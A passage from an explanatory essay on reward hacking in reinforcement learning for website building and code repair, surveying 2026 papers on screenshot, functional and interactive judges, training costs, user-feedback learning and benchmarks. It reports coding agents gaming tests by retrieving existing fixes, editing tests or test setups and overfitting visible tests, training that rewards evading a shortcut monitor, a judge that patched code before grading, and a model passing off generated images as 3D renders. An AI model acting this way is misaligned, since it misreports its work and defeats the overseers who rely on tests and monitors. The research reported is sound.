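$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

where $J$ is the average reward that a policy earns. In other words, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

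"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that, across all policies, including those that make random choices, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same score. A proxy of the second kind teaches nothing. The only exception is when the true reward itself doesn't distinguish between policies. The reward for Go is of the first kind because the proxy and the goal are the same.

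This is stricter than requiring better sites to get higher scores. Suppose a blank page is worth 0 to the club, a site that loses half of its bookings is worth 1, and a fully working site is worth 10. An evaluator scores them 0, 9 and 10, which is the right order. One model always builds the site that loses bookings, so its true average is 1 and its proxy average is 9. Another builds a blank page half the time and a fully working site the other half, so it averages 5 on both. Training raises the proxy average, so it favors the first model. An evaluator can therefore rank every pair of sites correctly and still push training the wrong way.

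The result changes if there are only finitely many policies to choose from. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the kitchen always and the attic nine times in ten then has a true reward of 1.9 and a proxy reward of 0.9, while cleaning only the attic has a reward of 1 on both. In a plain-language post about the work, also called *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse doubts that the finite case is much use in practice, because the unhackable proxies it allows may be almost identical to the true reward.

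In these theorems, a proxy counts as hackable if a single bad pair of policies exists, even if training would never find it. Skalse and colleagues say that this definition is arguably too strict. They point out that a dishwashing robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning its job, so it hardly matters that its reward ignores the climate.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical definition, which counts reward hacking only when the trained policy does worse on the true reward than a base policy, such as the model before training. In the table of features and security, the site starts with a value of 14, so hacking begins once features go above 8. A developer could use the proxy up to that point, but would need to measure security at least occasionally to know when to stop.

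### What an attempt costs

AlphaGo Zero's reward took almost no computation. Judging a web application with a browser agent takes much more. Tran and colleagues report that judging each workflow with Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $1.48 at March 2026 prices. Applications have 9.64 workflows on average, so judging one application costs about $14.27, while building one with the same model cost an average of $5.91.

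AlphaGo Zero's first training run took 4.9 million games. Judging that many applications would cost

$$4{,}900{,}000 \times \$14.27 \approx \$70\text{ million}$$

and matching the 29 million games of the longer run would cost over $400 million. A laboratory that runs its own models would pay less than these retail prices. A cheaper judge would also help, but only if its verdicts were any good. GPT-5.2 cost 9.3 cents per workflow, which would bring the $70 million down to about $4.4 million, but it agreed with human reviewers on only 36 per cent of steps.

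Time is also a problem. The most successful builder in the benchmark, GPT-5.3-Codex, averaged 75.8 minutes per application. At that speed, building 4.9 million applications would take about 700 years of computing, or 26 days with 10,000 builds running in parallel.

No developer would need to do this, because language models learn from far fewer attempts. Amazon's software-repair system used about 25,000 sandboxes per training run on average, and each attempt needs at least two sandboxes, so an average run had at most about 12,700 attempts. Judging that many web applications at $14.27 each would cost about $180,000, which is a lot for one experiment but affordable for a large AI company.

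### Why pretrained models need fewer attempts

AlphaGo Zero could start with random moves because one side always won. A model could not learn to program by starting with random typing. With 50 keys, the chance of typing one particular 100-character function is $50^{-100}$, or about 1 in $10^{170}$. Many other functions would also work, but far too few to make success likely. Every attempt would fail, so the training algorithm would have no differences in reward to learn from.

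Rad and colleagues derived a formula that leads to the same conclusion. If the model's probability of success, $p$, is zero, it stays at zero however long training continues. If $p is small, learning is slow. With a perfect evaluator, a model that succeeds half the time improves about 46 times as fast as one that succeeds 2 per cent of the time.

A model pretrained on millions of programs can already recognize a login page and write code to store a booking in a database, so reinforcement learning mostly has to make its better outputs more common. The score of the model that Plesner and colleagues trained rose from 0.487 to 0.900 after training on only 374 problems, which took about 64 hours of graphics processor time. Part of the gain may have come from learning to present answers in the required format, since the score penalized formatting errors.

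Rad and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can strengthen abilities a model already has but can't reliably add new ones. But their formula treats each task separately, and practice on easier tasks could raise a model's chance of solving a harder one from zero to a level high enough for the model to learn from it.

With fewer attempts, the judge's errors average out less. A pretrained model that can already make a page look convincing may need very little training to make a bad site look good.

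### One score for an hour of work

After a build that takes more than an hour, the model may receive a single number as its reward. Working out which actions earned that reward is called the credit assignment problem. In the benchmark by Tran and colleagues, GPT-5.2 used the browser 26.4 times per application, which was 13.6 per cent of its tool actions and implies about 190 such actions per build. Basic GRPO compares the build's reward with the group's average and applies the result equally to every action. If the site scores above that average, training reinforces both a careful check for double bookings and twenty minutes wasted on a misspelled file name.

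These accidents average out over enough attempts, but slowly. Useful actions appear more often in successful builds than in failed ones, while useless actions appear about equally often in both. Suppose a certain habit raises the chance of success from 50 to 55 per cent. For that difference to equal two standard errors, we would need about 800 builds with the habit and 800 without it. Judging them at $14.27 each would cost about $23,000. The same builds also provide evidence about many other habits, which spreads the cost, but small improvements are still hard to detect.

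Early mistakes make it harder to assign blame to the right actions. Yao and colleagues point out that a wrong guess about the cause of a fault affects which files an agent opens next and which repairs look sensible, so one mistake can lead to a long, coherent but useless attempt. The later actions may all be reasonable given the wrong guess, yet they get as much blame as the guess itself.

Delay also limits how often training can update the model. The runs by Plesner and colleagues had around 260 updates. If each update had to wait for a 76-minute build, the 260 updates would take almost two weeks, however many computers were available. Training can continue with attempts from slightly older versions of the model, but those attempts reflect the current version's behavior less accurately.

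Go programs estimated the value of a position by playing it out many times. A coding system could do the same by saving a half-built site and finishing it in 32 different ways. With 38 minutes of work left in each, evaluating that one point in the build would take 20 hours of computing. Yao and colleagues consider this approach impractical for long tasks, so they had a judge score unfinished attempts against rubrics instead. To reduce the judge's errors, they adjusted the weights of the criteria to fit earlier test results, which raised agreement with the tests from 66 to 73 per cent on new pairs, and discarded groups of attempts that the judge could hardly tell apart.

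Another option is to test each part of the site as soon as the model finishes it. A reward for every workflow that passes would arrive sooner and be easier to trace to particular actions. But if the model could earn the reward again by breaking a feature and repairing it, the reward would have the same flaw as the one in the boat race. Rewarding the change in the number of passing workflows avoids this, but requires running all the workflows again after each step. For a build with 20 steps, that would cost about $285 at the same prices.

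## What happens when models are trained on web-development rewards

In 2026 several groups trained models on rewards for building websites. Most of the models improved a lot, but mainly on what the reward measured. Some of the reported gains also look larger than they are, because the researchers used the same kind of evaluator for training and testing.

### A reward based mostly on screenshots

Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *WebGen-R1*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to build websites with several pages. They decided against having a browser agent test every attempt, because it would cost too much and its scores would be unreliable. Instead, each attempt goes through a series of cheaper checks:

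1. The model writes its pages into a ready-made project template, so it can't break the basic configuration.
2. A program checks that the required files and commands are there. If they aren't, the reward is 0.
3. The system builds the site and opens it in a browser. If the build fails, the reward is 0.
4. If the site renders, the reward is

$$R = s_{\text{vis}} + 0.1\,s_{\text{func}} + 0.1\,s_{\text{cot}}$$

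Here $s_{\text{vis}}$ is a score from 0 to 5 that GPT-4o gives to screenshots of the site. The second term, $s_{\text{func}}$, is 1 if the logs contain no errors and 0 otherwise. The third, $s_{\text{cot}}$, is 1 if the model being trained wrote out its reasoning in the required format.

The screenshots account for 5 of the 5.2 available points. Jiang, Cai and colleagues call the second term "functional integrity", but a "Book" button that does nothing still gets full marks for it because it causes no error. A screenshot can show GPT-4o that a booking form exists, but not whether the form stores a booking.

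To measure the results, they used WebGen-Bench, a set of 101 requests with functional checks that a browser agent carries out. The model first learned to imitate 600 sites written by GPT-4.1, and reinforcement learning came second:

| | Starting model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites that pass the functional checks | 1.6% | 20.1% | 29.2% |
| Sites that render | 30.6% | 30.7% | 95.9% |

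Imitation produced two thirds of the gain in functionality, while reinforcement learning mostly taught the model to build sites that render. If both rows are percentages of all 101 requests, the share of rendered sites that work fell from about 65 to 30 per cent. Many of the newly rendered sites look finished but don't work. Many may also be for harder requests, so the lower share doesn't mean the model got worse.

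The trained model came close to GPT-4.1 on design but fell well behind on what the site does. It passed 54.9 per cent of the design checks, compared with 57.7 per cent for GPT-4.1, and 15.9 per cent of the checks on what the site does, compared with 38.1 per cent.

The trained model also scored highest for appearance among the 16 models compared, with 3.94 out of 5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 3.90, although almost twice as many of its sites passed the functional checks. However, GPT-4o gave both these scores and the ones used in training, so the model had been trained to raise this judge's scores. Three front-end developers also rated 101 sites, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with the reward, which gives it some independent support.

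When Jiang, Cai and colleagues put more weight on error-free logs, functional success tended to fall, at least when the weight on the reasoning format was small. This may be because the easiest way to avoid errors is to write code that does less.

### A reward that gives function half the weight

*WebVibe* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests what each site does, which requires a set of checks for every request. It produces the checks and a working site before the request. A model plans a site, a program turns the plan into a list of checks, and another model builds the site. If the site passes in a real browser, a model writes the request, mentioning only features confirmed there. The request comes with screenshots of every page and the images to use. This avoids the mismatch between instructions and tests that affects many repair tasks, because at least one site is known to satisfy both.

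The process produced 31,542 sites, which the researchers used first for imitation. For reinforcement learning, the reward for an attempt $Y$ is

$$R(Y) = g(Y)\,\bigl(0.5\,F(Y) + 0.5\,V(Y)\bigr)$$

The gate $g$ is 1 if the code is complete, runs without errors and displays something, and 0 otherwise. $F$ is the share of checks that pass. $V$ is a model judge's rating of how closely the pages resemble the original site, including how they look after particular clicks. A page that the test can't reach gets 0.

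To pass a check, a feature has to produce the right result, so a button that only lights up fails. After a search, for example, the matching items have to appear and the others have to disappear.

A booking site with perfect pages and no working controls could get all 5.2 points under the *WebGen-R1* formula. Under the *WebVibe* formula, $F$ is 0, so the site gets at most half the reward. In practice it gets less, because the test can't reach the pages that should follow a click.

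The two benchmarks that Jiang, Xia and colleagues used give quite different impressions of their 9-billion-parameter model:

| Benchmark | Starting model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVibeBench: 200 sites from the same process, scored with the reward formula | 10.8 | 69.7 | 77.4 |
| Vision2Web: 66 projects from another group, with functions tested by a browser agent | 21.2 | 27.8 | 48.2 |

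On WebVibeBench, the trained model beat the best model from any other group, GLM-5.3-Flash, by 28 points. On Vision2Web, MiMo-V2.6-Flash scored 49.7, slightly higher than the trained model, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62.5 when it could work over many turns. The Vision2Web result is a better measure of how much the model improved in general.

Reinforcement learning contributed little on the first benchmark but about three quarters of the gain on the second, partly because it taught the model to finish its code. After imitation, the model sometimes repeated the same block of code until it ran out of space, and the gate gives unfinished code a reward of 0.

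Jiang, Xia and colleagues also used more of what the browser records. When an attempt failed a check, they gave a copy of the model a log of the test and screenshots from before and after the failed click, for both the attempt and the original site. The copy used these to reassess each token of the attempt, and training moved the model toward those assessments. This helped with credit assignment because the model got feedback on each token, not just one score for the whole site. After 100 updates, the functional score on Vision2Web was 50.5 with this method and 43.4 with plain GRPO.

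### What the rewards leave out

A third reward gives function even more weight. Chen, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *WebGrader*, calculate

$$R = 0.7 \cdot 5I + 0.3A$$

where $I$ is the weighted share of required workflows that pass and $A$ is a score from 0 to 5 for appearance. A model first lists the workflows from the request alone. Only then does the system look at the generated site to find the right buttons, so a missing feature counts as a failure.

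| Dimension | *WebGen-R1* | *WebVibe* | *WebGrader* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions and workflows | Only what shows in screenshots and error logs | Links, searches, filters, forms and similar controls | Workflows taken from the request |
| Stored data and outside services | Not measured | Not measured | Partly, for example whether data survive a page refresh |
| Appearance | 96% of the reward | 50%, by resemblance to the original site | 30% |
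| Fit to intent | Screenshots compared with the request | Resemblance to the original site | Whatever the request states or implies |

None of the three rewards measures accessibility, security, speed under load or ease of later change. Ease of use counts only as far as a judge can see it in a picture. In *WebVibe*, each site is a single file that runs in the browser without contacting any other computer. Members of a sports club using such a site would share no database, so their court bookings could never conflict. Training on these sites gives a model no practice at preventing double bookings or at keeping one member's details from another.

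The weights on function and appearance affect the pages a model produces. *WebUIProof* found that rewarding only interaction tests tended to produce minimal pages that worked, while rewarding only appearance produced better-looking pages that might not work. Its combined reward used both, along with checks that the site builds. A 14-billion-parameter model scored 26.1 after imitation training, 38.8 with a reward based on screenshots alone and 41.8 with the combined reward. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the scores were 23.8, 27.1 and 33.4.

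The screenshot reward thus produced about four fifths of the improvement in one model and a third in the other, even though the scores come from functional tests. One likely reason is that a site has to build before anyone can take a screenshot of it. The larger model's build failures fell from 56 to 41 per cent when it was trained with the screenshot reward alone.

Chen and colleagues also report that their 8-billion-parameter model reached 52.0 per cent functional success on WebGen-Bench, against 44.1 per cent for the same kind of model trained on a reward that combined appearance with browser scripts. The benchmark has its own test cases and browser agent, so the gain was measured with a different evaluator from the one used in training.

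### Judges that read code and judges that click

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team compared three judges as rewards for front-end tasks. Two were static: a visual judge and a hybrid judge that combined screenshots with code. The third was the interactive judge that plans a list of clicks and watches a recording of the results.

The model learned to raise its scores from the static judges by writing more and more styling and scripting code. When it was trained with the interactive judge instead, its code stayed about the same length and it scored higher on test tasks.

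The Qwen team's explanation, that the interactive judge scores how the page behaves instead of its code, is a bit too simple because the judge also receives the code. More plausibly, the recording lets the judge check whether the code does what it appears to do. The team's instructions tell a static judge that it can verify dynamic behaviour only through the code, so long, convincing code for a booking form could earn points even if the form doesn't work.

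The Qwen team generated four pages for each request, had the interactive judge select among them, and trained a model to imitate the selected pages. The model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. The team didn't compare this with training on randomly chosen pages, so some of the gain may come from the additional training itself.

Chi and colleagues tested interaction as a reward in a different way. They trained a reward model to predict, from recordings alone, which of two sites a user would prefer. To save money, a program made the recordings by clicking on visible controls at random. A second reward model received only the code. They then used each reward model to train a copy of the same 9-billion-parameter model. Each run had 35 updates of 3,072 attempts, or about 107,500 websites, and both runs penalised sites that failed to build or render.

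The model trained on recordings had a win rate 6.7 percentage points higher than the starting model's. An automatic judge decided the wins, comparing only sites that built and rendered. Chi and colleagues had calibrated this judge to their public leaderboard. On the test requests, 88.5 per cent of the sites from the model trained on recordings built, compared with 81.3 per cent for the model trained on code.

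The interactive reward led to noticeably shorter code than the code-only reward, but the paper describes the size of the effect in two different ways, as 35.7 per cent less code and as 35.7 per cent less growth in code. If the starting model wrote 1,000 lines and the code-only reward raised this to 2,000, the first description would mean 1,286 lines and the second 1,643.

Training with recordings of random clicks did not lead to clearly better sites than training with the code-only reward. Chi and colleagues describe the quality as comparable. The 6.7-point gain is over the starting model, not over the model trained with the code-only reward. Each reward was also used in only one training run, so luck may explain part of the difference. Still, it is encouraging that a model could learn from these recordings, using a reward model that predicts users' choices only about two thirds of the time.

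A judge that uses the application can also have weaknesses that a model learns to exploit. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model mostly on requests for small browser games. A browser agent played each game for up to eight turns, and GPT-5.6 Terra scored both the individual steps and the whole session. The researchers then added three improvements and tested each version on a separate set of games and on WebGen-Bench:

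| Reward | Games: appearance | Games: function | WebGen-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 81.5 | 56.1 | 48.8 |
| Interactive judge | 71.3 | 60.5 | 52.2 |
| With a penalty for looking worse than the starting model's pages | 82.7 | 57.3 | 55.5 |
| With a penalty for looking worse than GPT-5.5's pages instead | 82.3 | 58.2 | 56.8 |
| With extra credit for code that ran during successful actions | 87.5 | 63.2 | 56.9 |

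Training with the interactive judge alone made the games work better but look much worse. The judge scored a screenshot after every step, so the reward included appearance. But when the games also became more reliable, the judge missed how much the model was simplifying its designs. WebGen-Bench scores improved steadily even as the games' appearance got worse.

The penalty fixed this by giving the judge something to compare with. If $R_{\text{GUI}}$ is the interactive judge's score and $D$ is how much worse the page looks than the reference page, both out of 100, the reward becomes

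$$r = \frac{R_{\text{GUI}} - D}{100}$$

where $D$ is 0 if the page looks at least as good as the reference. The starting model's own pages worked as references at first, but several scores slipped later in training. With GPT-5.5's pages the gains lasted, probably because the model didn't overtake the references so soon.

### Monitoring how a model passes its tests

The length of code and how convincing it looks don't affect whether it passes software tests, but a coding agent may find ways to pass them without doing the work. The Qwen team examined this problem in tasks where an agent has to repair a code repository, and found several kinds of shortcut, including retrieving an existing solution, looking up the fix elsewhere, changing the tests or the test setup, and writing code that fits only the visible tests.

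They had already removed the later history of each repository and cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it. Even so, attempts that took the shortcut of retrieving an existing solution passed 72 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for all attempts. Attempts that changed the test setup passed only 41 per cent of the time, but changing the setup may not have lowered the chance of passing, since an agent may be more likely to try it on tasks it can't solve.

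The team then added a monitor to the training. It reads the record of each attempt, including the commands, the network requests and the files opened, and lowers the reward if it finds a suspicious pattern. At intervals, a reviewing agent reads recent attempts to look for new kinds of shortcut, and the team adds any that recur to the monitor's list. These are the averages on three sets of repair tasks:

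| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by a shortcut that the monitor detects | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed without triggering the monitor ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The last row, the sum of the other two, shows why test results alone would have been misleading. The model trained without the monitor passed more tests, so a developer who looked only at the pass rate would have chosen it. Late in its training, clean passes dropped sharply while the overall pass rate could stay high.

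Some of the 20-point gain in clean passes probably comes from tasks that the model could already solve, rather than from the monitor making it better at repairs. Without the monitor, an attempt that used a shortcut counted as a failure even if the model could have done the repair properly.

A pass also counts as clean whenever the monitor finds nothing, even if the model took a shortcut that isn't on the monitor's list. Training against the monitor therefore rewards the model for avoiding detection as well as for avoiding shortcuts. The monitor may also flag legitimate work as a shortcut, because looking through a project's history is often a normal part of fixing it. A stronger test would have people, or a second monitor not used in training, examine a sample of the clean passes.

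### Learning from users' reactions

The people who asked for the software can judge it without a written specification. *The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen team collected 125,528 work sessions in which senior engineers at the company used a coding assistant. A model judge labelled each reply from an engineer as positive, neutral or negative about the assistant's latest work. "No, revert it" is clearly negative, and repeating a request in different words also suggests that the assistant got it wrong.

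Excluding the opening requests, 76.6 per cent of the rounds were neutral, 20.0 per cent negative and 3.5 per cent positive. Satisfied engineers usually moved on to the next task without comment. Complaints were much clearer, and the judge was highly confident about 82 per cent of the negative labels but only 19 per cent of the neutral ones.

This leaves few examples of praise to learn from, and complaints are hard to use. The team first trained the model to imitate the sessions, giving less weight to work that drew a complaint. Ignoring that work lowered the average score on three sets of repair tasks from 41.8 to 37.2 per cent, while reducing its weight by a fifth raised the score to 44.4 per cent. An attempt that ends in a complaint may still contain many sensible steps, so throwing it away loses useful examples.

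A second method, Span-KTO, pushes the model away from rejected work. It treats all the work between two replies as one stretch, $S$, and calculates

$$r(S) = \sum_{t \in S} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)}$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_t)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to token $y_t$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)$ is the probability that the starting model gave it. Training raises $r$ for stretches that users approved of and lowers it for those they rejected. The model continues to imitate the neutral stretches. This differs from the usual reinforcement learning loop because the model learns from old sessions and doesn't produce new attempts for the engineers to judge.

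Span-KTO did better than plain imitation of the same sessions on all five benchmarks. For example, the score rose from 54.2 to 59.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.8 to 28.1 per cent on an internal set of software tasks. None of the benchmarks measures user satisfaction, which is the main reason for learning from users. The gains show that users' reactions contain useful information about writing correct code, but not that the model got better at working out what people want.

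User feedback also has several biases:

- The users were senior engineers at one company. A tennis club's secretary would notice different problems and describe them less precisely.
- People complain only about what they notice, so the committee that preferred the leaky site would have sent a positive reaction.
- Silence is ambiguous. Someone who moves on may be satisfied, or may have given up or not yet tried the feature.
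- Users can be unfair, and they sometimes reject work that followed their instructions. The judge recorded whether each complaint was reasonable, but this adds another judgement that could be wrong.
- The judge had instructions to choose neutral when in doubt, so it probably missed some mild praise and criticism.

### Does the evaluator have to keep changing?

AlphaGo Zero's reward stayed the same from its first random game to superhuman play, so the Qwen team's conclusion that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves is too strong if taken literally. It is more plausible if limited to proxy rewards.

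Several of the results above fit this narrower claim. Static judges rewarded increasingly long code, appearance declined under an interactive judge, and shortcuts came to account for a large share of the passes in the unmonitored repair runs. In the games experiment, the weaker reference pages were useful early on but less useful later.

But models also improved with fixed rewards. *WebGen-R1* and *WebVibe* kept the same reward formula throughout training, and Chi and colleagues kept the same reward model. In all three cases, the improvement extended to benchmarks or judges that differed from the reward. *WebVibe*'s functional score on Vision2Web was still rising between 100 and 200 updates, from 50.5 to 55.2. These runs lasted only 35 to 400 updates and mostly involved small models. They show that a fixed reward can be useful for a while, but it could still fail later in training.

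The monitoring experiment doesn't settle the question either, because it compared a monitor that the team kept updating with no monitor at all. A monitor with a fixed list might have done nearly as well. To find out, the team would need to train two copies of a model, one with a fixed monitor and one with an updated monitor, and have independent reviewers check both.

*WebGrader* takes a middle course, improving the grader first and then freezing it. Chen and colleagues started with 100 working web applications and made 778 versions of them, each with one known fault. They ran the grader on some of these, looked for the causes of its mistakes and proposed small corrections. They kept a correction only if it helped on a separate set of applications and caused no new mistakes there. After three rounds they froze the grader and used it for all of the training. The good result on WebGen-Bench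 shows that a grader can be improved without changing it during training. It doesn't show how long the frozen grader would stay reliable, or whether it would detect faults unlike the ones its designers planted.

Changing an evaluator can also make it worse. For tasks that require writing a whole code library, the Qwen team revised a judging agent's instructions several times and compared its choices with hidden test results. Early versions often read the code without running it. Some repaired the code before grading it, or explained away failed tests. Over the first four numbered versions, the share of tasks where the agent picked the best attempt rose from 57.9 to 67.4 per cent. The fifth version added more detailed rules, and the share fell to 59.6 per cent.

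The team could see that the fifth version was a mistake because they could compare it with the hidden tests. *WebGrader* had planted faults to check against, and the games experiment had reference pages from a stronger model. An evaluator that improves along with the policy needs an outside standard like these. For the parts of a request that nobody has written down, the only such standard is the judgement of the people who made the request.

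## Does the lack of good evaluators limit reinforcement learning beyond games?

The argument that it does has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Reinforcement learning makes a model better at whatever the reward measures.
2. Open-ended tasks, such as building the tennis club's site, have no reward that faithfully measures what people want.
3. So reinforcement learning improves models less on open-ended tasks than on games, or improves them in the wrong direction.

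The first premise is nearly true by definition. The second is true of the club's site and, to different degrees, of most paid work. But two doubtful assumptions underlie the stronger conclusion people often draw, that models will stay poor at open-ended work until somebody invents much better evaluators. One is that models can't acquire the same abilities in some other way, and the other is that a flawed reward is of little use.

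### From winning the game to practising a task

Willison (2024) quotes an early version of this argument by Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders. In August 2024, companies mostly applied reinforcement learning to language models by training a reward model to predict which answers people would prefer. Karpathy called the reward model "just a vibe check", because it scores what looks good to people and not whether the answer solves the problem. Companies also had to stop training early, because the language model soon learned to game the score. Karpathy thought nobody had convincingly shown real reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain at scale, because such domains have no equivalent of winning the game. His examples of open-domain tasks were summarising an article, answering a slightly ambiguous question about installing software, telling a joke and rewriting Java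 code in Python.

The last example turned out easier than the others. A computer can run the Java and Python programs on the same thousand inputs and compare the results, which gives a reward about as good as any test suite's. The shift to training on such checkable problems began with o1, which OpenAI announced a month after Karpathy's remarks.

By November 2025, Karpathy was describing the difference as a matter of degree. He writes, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that the best predictor of how well AI will do a task is how far an AI can "practice" it. The task has to be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that the model can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each one. This is close to Wei's verifier's law. The club's site is resettable if the training system restores the database and empties the test mailbox after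 each attempt. It is fairly efficient, since a model can build a site in under an hour. It is only partly rewardable, because no automatic process can score the cancellation rule.

### Evidence from mathematics

Mathematics fits Karpathy's account well. A computer can compare a numerical answer with the correct one, and it can check a whole proof written in a suitable formal language. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new Claude model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that is, to rewrite it so that a computer can verify every step.

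Models have done less well at office work. The research group Epoch AI tested them on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of the six models tested, including the successors of those two, met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

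The same model can be almost perfect on very hard mathematics problems and fall short at planning a project. A lack of good evaluators for planning could explain this, but so could a difference in training data. Mathematicians have published huge numbers of worked solutions, while few people write down how they planned a project. The two explanations overlap, because a company that can check answers can also generate solutions, keep the correct ones and train on those. Benchmarks may also exaggerate the contrast. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, so we hear most about progress on those tasks.

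Another explanation is that companies work hardest on what they care about most. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, compares models on indices that combine many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Mathematics is equally easy to check for OpenAI and Anthropic, so verifiability can't explain why their models have different strengths, but their priorities or data might. The gap is small, though, and it doesn't explain why both companies' models are so good at mathematics.

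A similar puzzle comes up within programming. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* measures how code deteriorates as an agent keeps working on it, using 36 problems with 196 checkpoints. GPT-6 Astra solved 69 per cent of the checkpoints when only the core requirements counted, and 16 per cent under the strictest scoring. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 71 and 14 per cent. Programs can compute both scores, so a company could reward either. The lack of an evaluator therefore can't by itself explain the low strict scores. Companies may not have trained for this kind of work, or it may just be hard.

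Separating these explanations properly would require varying the evaluator while keeping the model, data and effort the same. The experiments on training models to build websites come closest to this. They show that changing the reward changes what a model gets better at, but they used small models and short training runs.

### Freelance projects that people judge

The strong version of the argument predicts slow progress on work that no program can score. The Remote Labor Index is a good test of this. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 real projects from 23 areas of freelance work, including architecture, video animation, data analysis and web applications. The projects took professionals over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000 in total. Human judges compare each AI result with the one a paid professional delivered, and the main score is the share of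 projects where the AI's work is at least as good.

When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent, or 6 projects out of 240. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5 by mid-2026, or 38 projects. In November Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects, and around 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

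This result is hard to reconcile with the strong version of the claim. Nobody has an exact reward for an engagement ring design or an advertisement for a tree surgeon, yet the best score rose more than sixteenfold in about a year. Better evaluators may still explain part of the improvement, because companies may have hired professionals to grade similar work or built better model judges. Some of it also came from giving agents more help. For the 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent over 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticise its work.

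Models' successes don't closely follow how easy the work is to check, either. According to the Center for AI Safety, models finish some digital art in minutes but can't yet transcribe music, although a transcription is easier to check than a picture. A model's success rate also doesn't fall on projects that took the professional longer.

### A judge that became less accurate

The same project provides some of the best evidence that evaluators are a problem. Human judging is expensive, so the researchers built an automatic judge. It opens both versions of the work in the right applications, inspects them and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. They adjusted its threshold until it accepted about 3 per cent of the work of four earlier models, as people did. Then they tried it on two newer models:

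| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automatic judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Even if the judge accepted all the GPT-5.5 work that people accepted, people had rejected at least 65 per cent of what it accepted ((17.9 − 6.25) / 17.9 ≈ 0.65). The judge still ranked the models almost correctly, with a correlation of 0.90. Judges of web applications likewise rank well but assess individual applications poorly.

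For one project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture, but it had used an image generator instead of rendering the 3D model, which was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D project and look at the geometry to find this out. The Center for AI Safety argues that a judge that can't operate the software reliably will miss such fakes, because it shares the weaknesses of the agents it grades.

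### Vibe Code Bench in December 2026

Building whole web applications has also improved quickly. The best score that Tran and colleagues reported in March 2026 was 61.8 per cent of workflows. The scores for December come from Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026):

| Model | Workflows passed | Steps needed to pass a workflow | Cost per application | Building time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, March | 61.8% | 90% | $11.91 | 76 minutes |
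| Claude Fable 5.2, December | 83.5% | All | $22.13 | 41 minutes |
| Muse Ember, December | 64.0% | All | $0.05 | 3 minutes |

The March and December scores aren't directly comparable. In November, Vals AI began requiring every step of a workflow to succeed, corrected some tests and added a second model to review each reported failure. The stricter rule lowers scores, and the review can only raise them. All the scores fell when Vals AI regraded existing applications, so the real improvement since March is probably more than the 22 points in the table. Despite the stricter grading, a model that costs five cents per application now does about as well as the best one did in March.

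However, the benchmark omits much of what makes evaluation difficult. Vals AI wrote the descriptions to be unambiguous, unlike the tennis club's one-sentence request. The scores show that models have become good at building what a description specifies, but are little evidence of how well they guess what it leaves out.

### Learning without a perfect evaluator

Models can get better at open-ended work in several ways that don't need an exact reward. The first is pretraining. A model that has read the code of thousands of booking sites has probably seen rules about cancellations, guests and rain, even though nobody scored it on them. It therefore has a reasonable idea of what clubs tend to want. In a 2025 essay, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the AI alignment researcher Steven Byrnes estimates that the abilities of language models come overwhelmingly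 from pretraining. Companies have since done much more reinforcement learning, so pretraining's share may have changed.

Skills can also transfer from tasks with good tests. A model that learns to repair software has to read error messages, run programs and find out why data went missing, all of which are useful for building the club's site. Across 16 models, Tran and colleagues found that those that used a browser more while building, mostly to test their own work, tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.72). Training on checkable tasks could plausibly teach this habit of testing, but better models may also just test more, and the correlation doesn't show where the habit came from.

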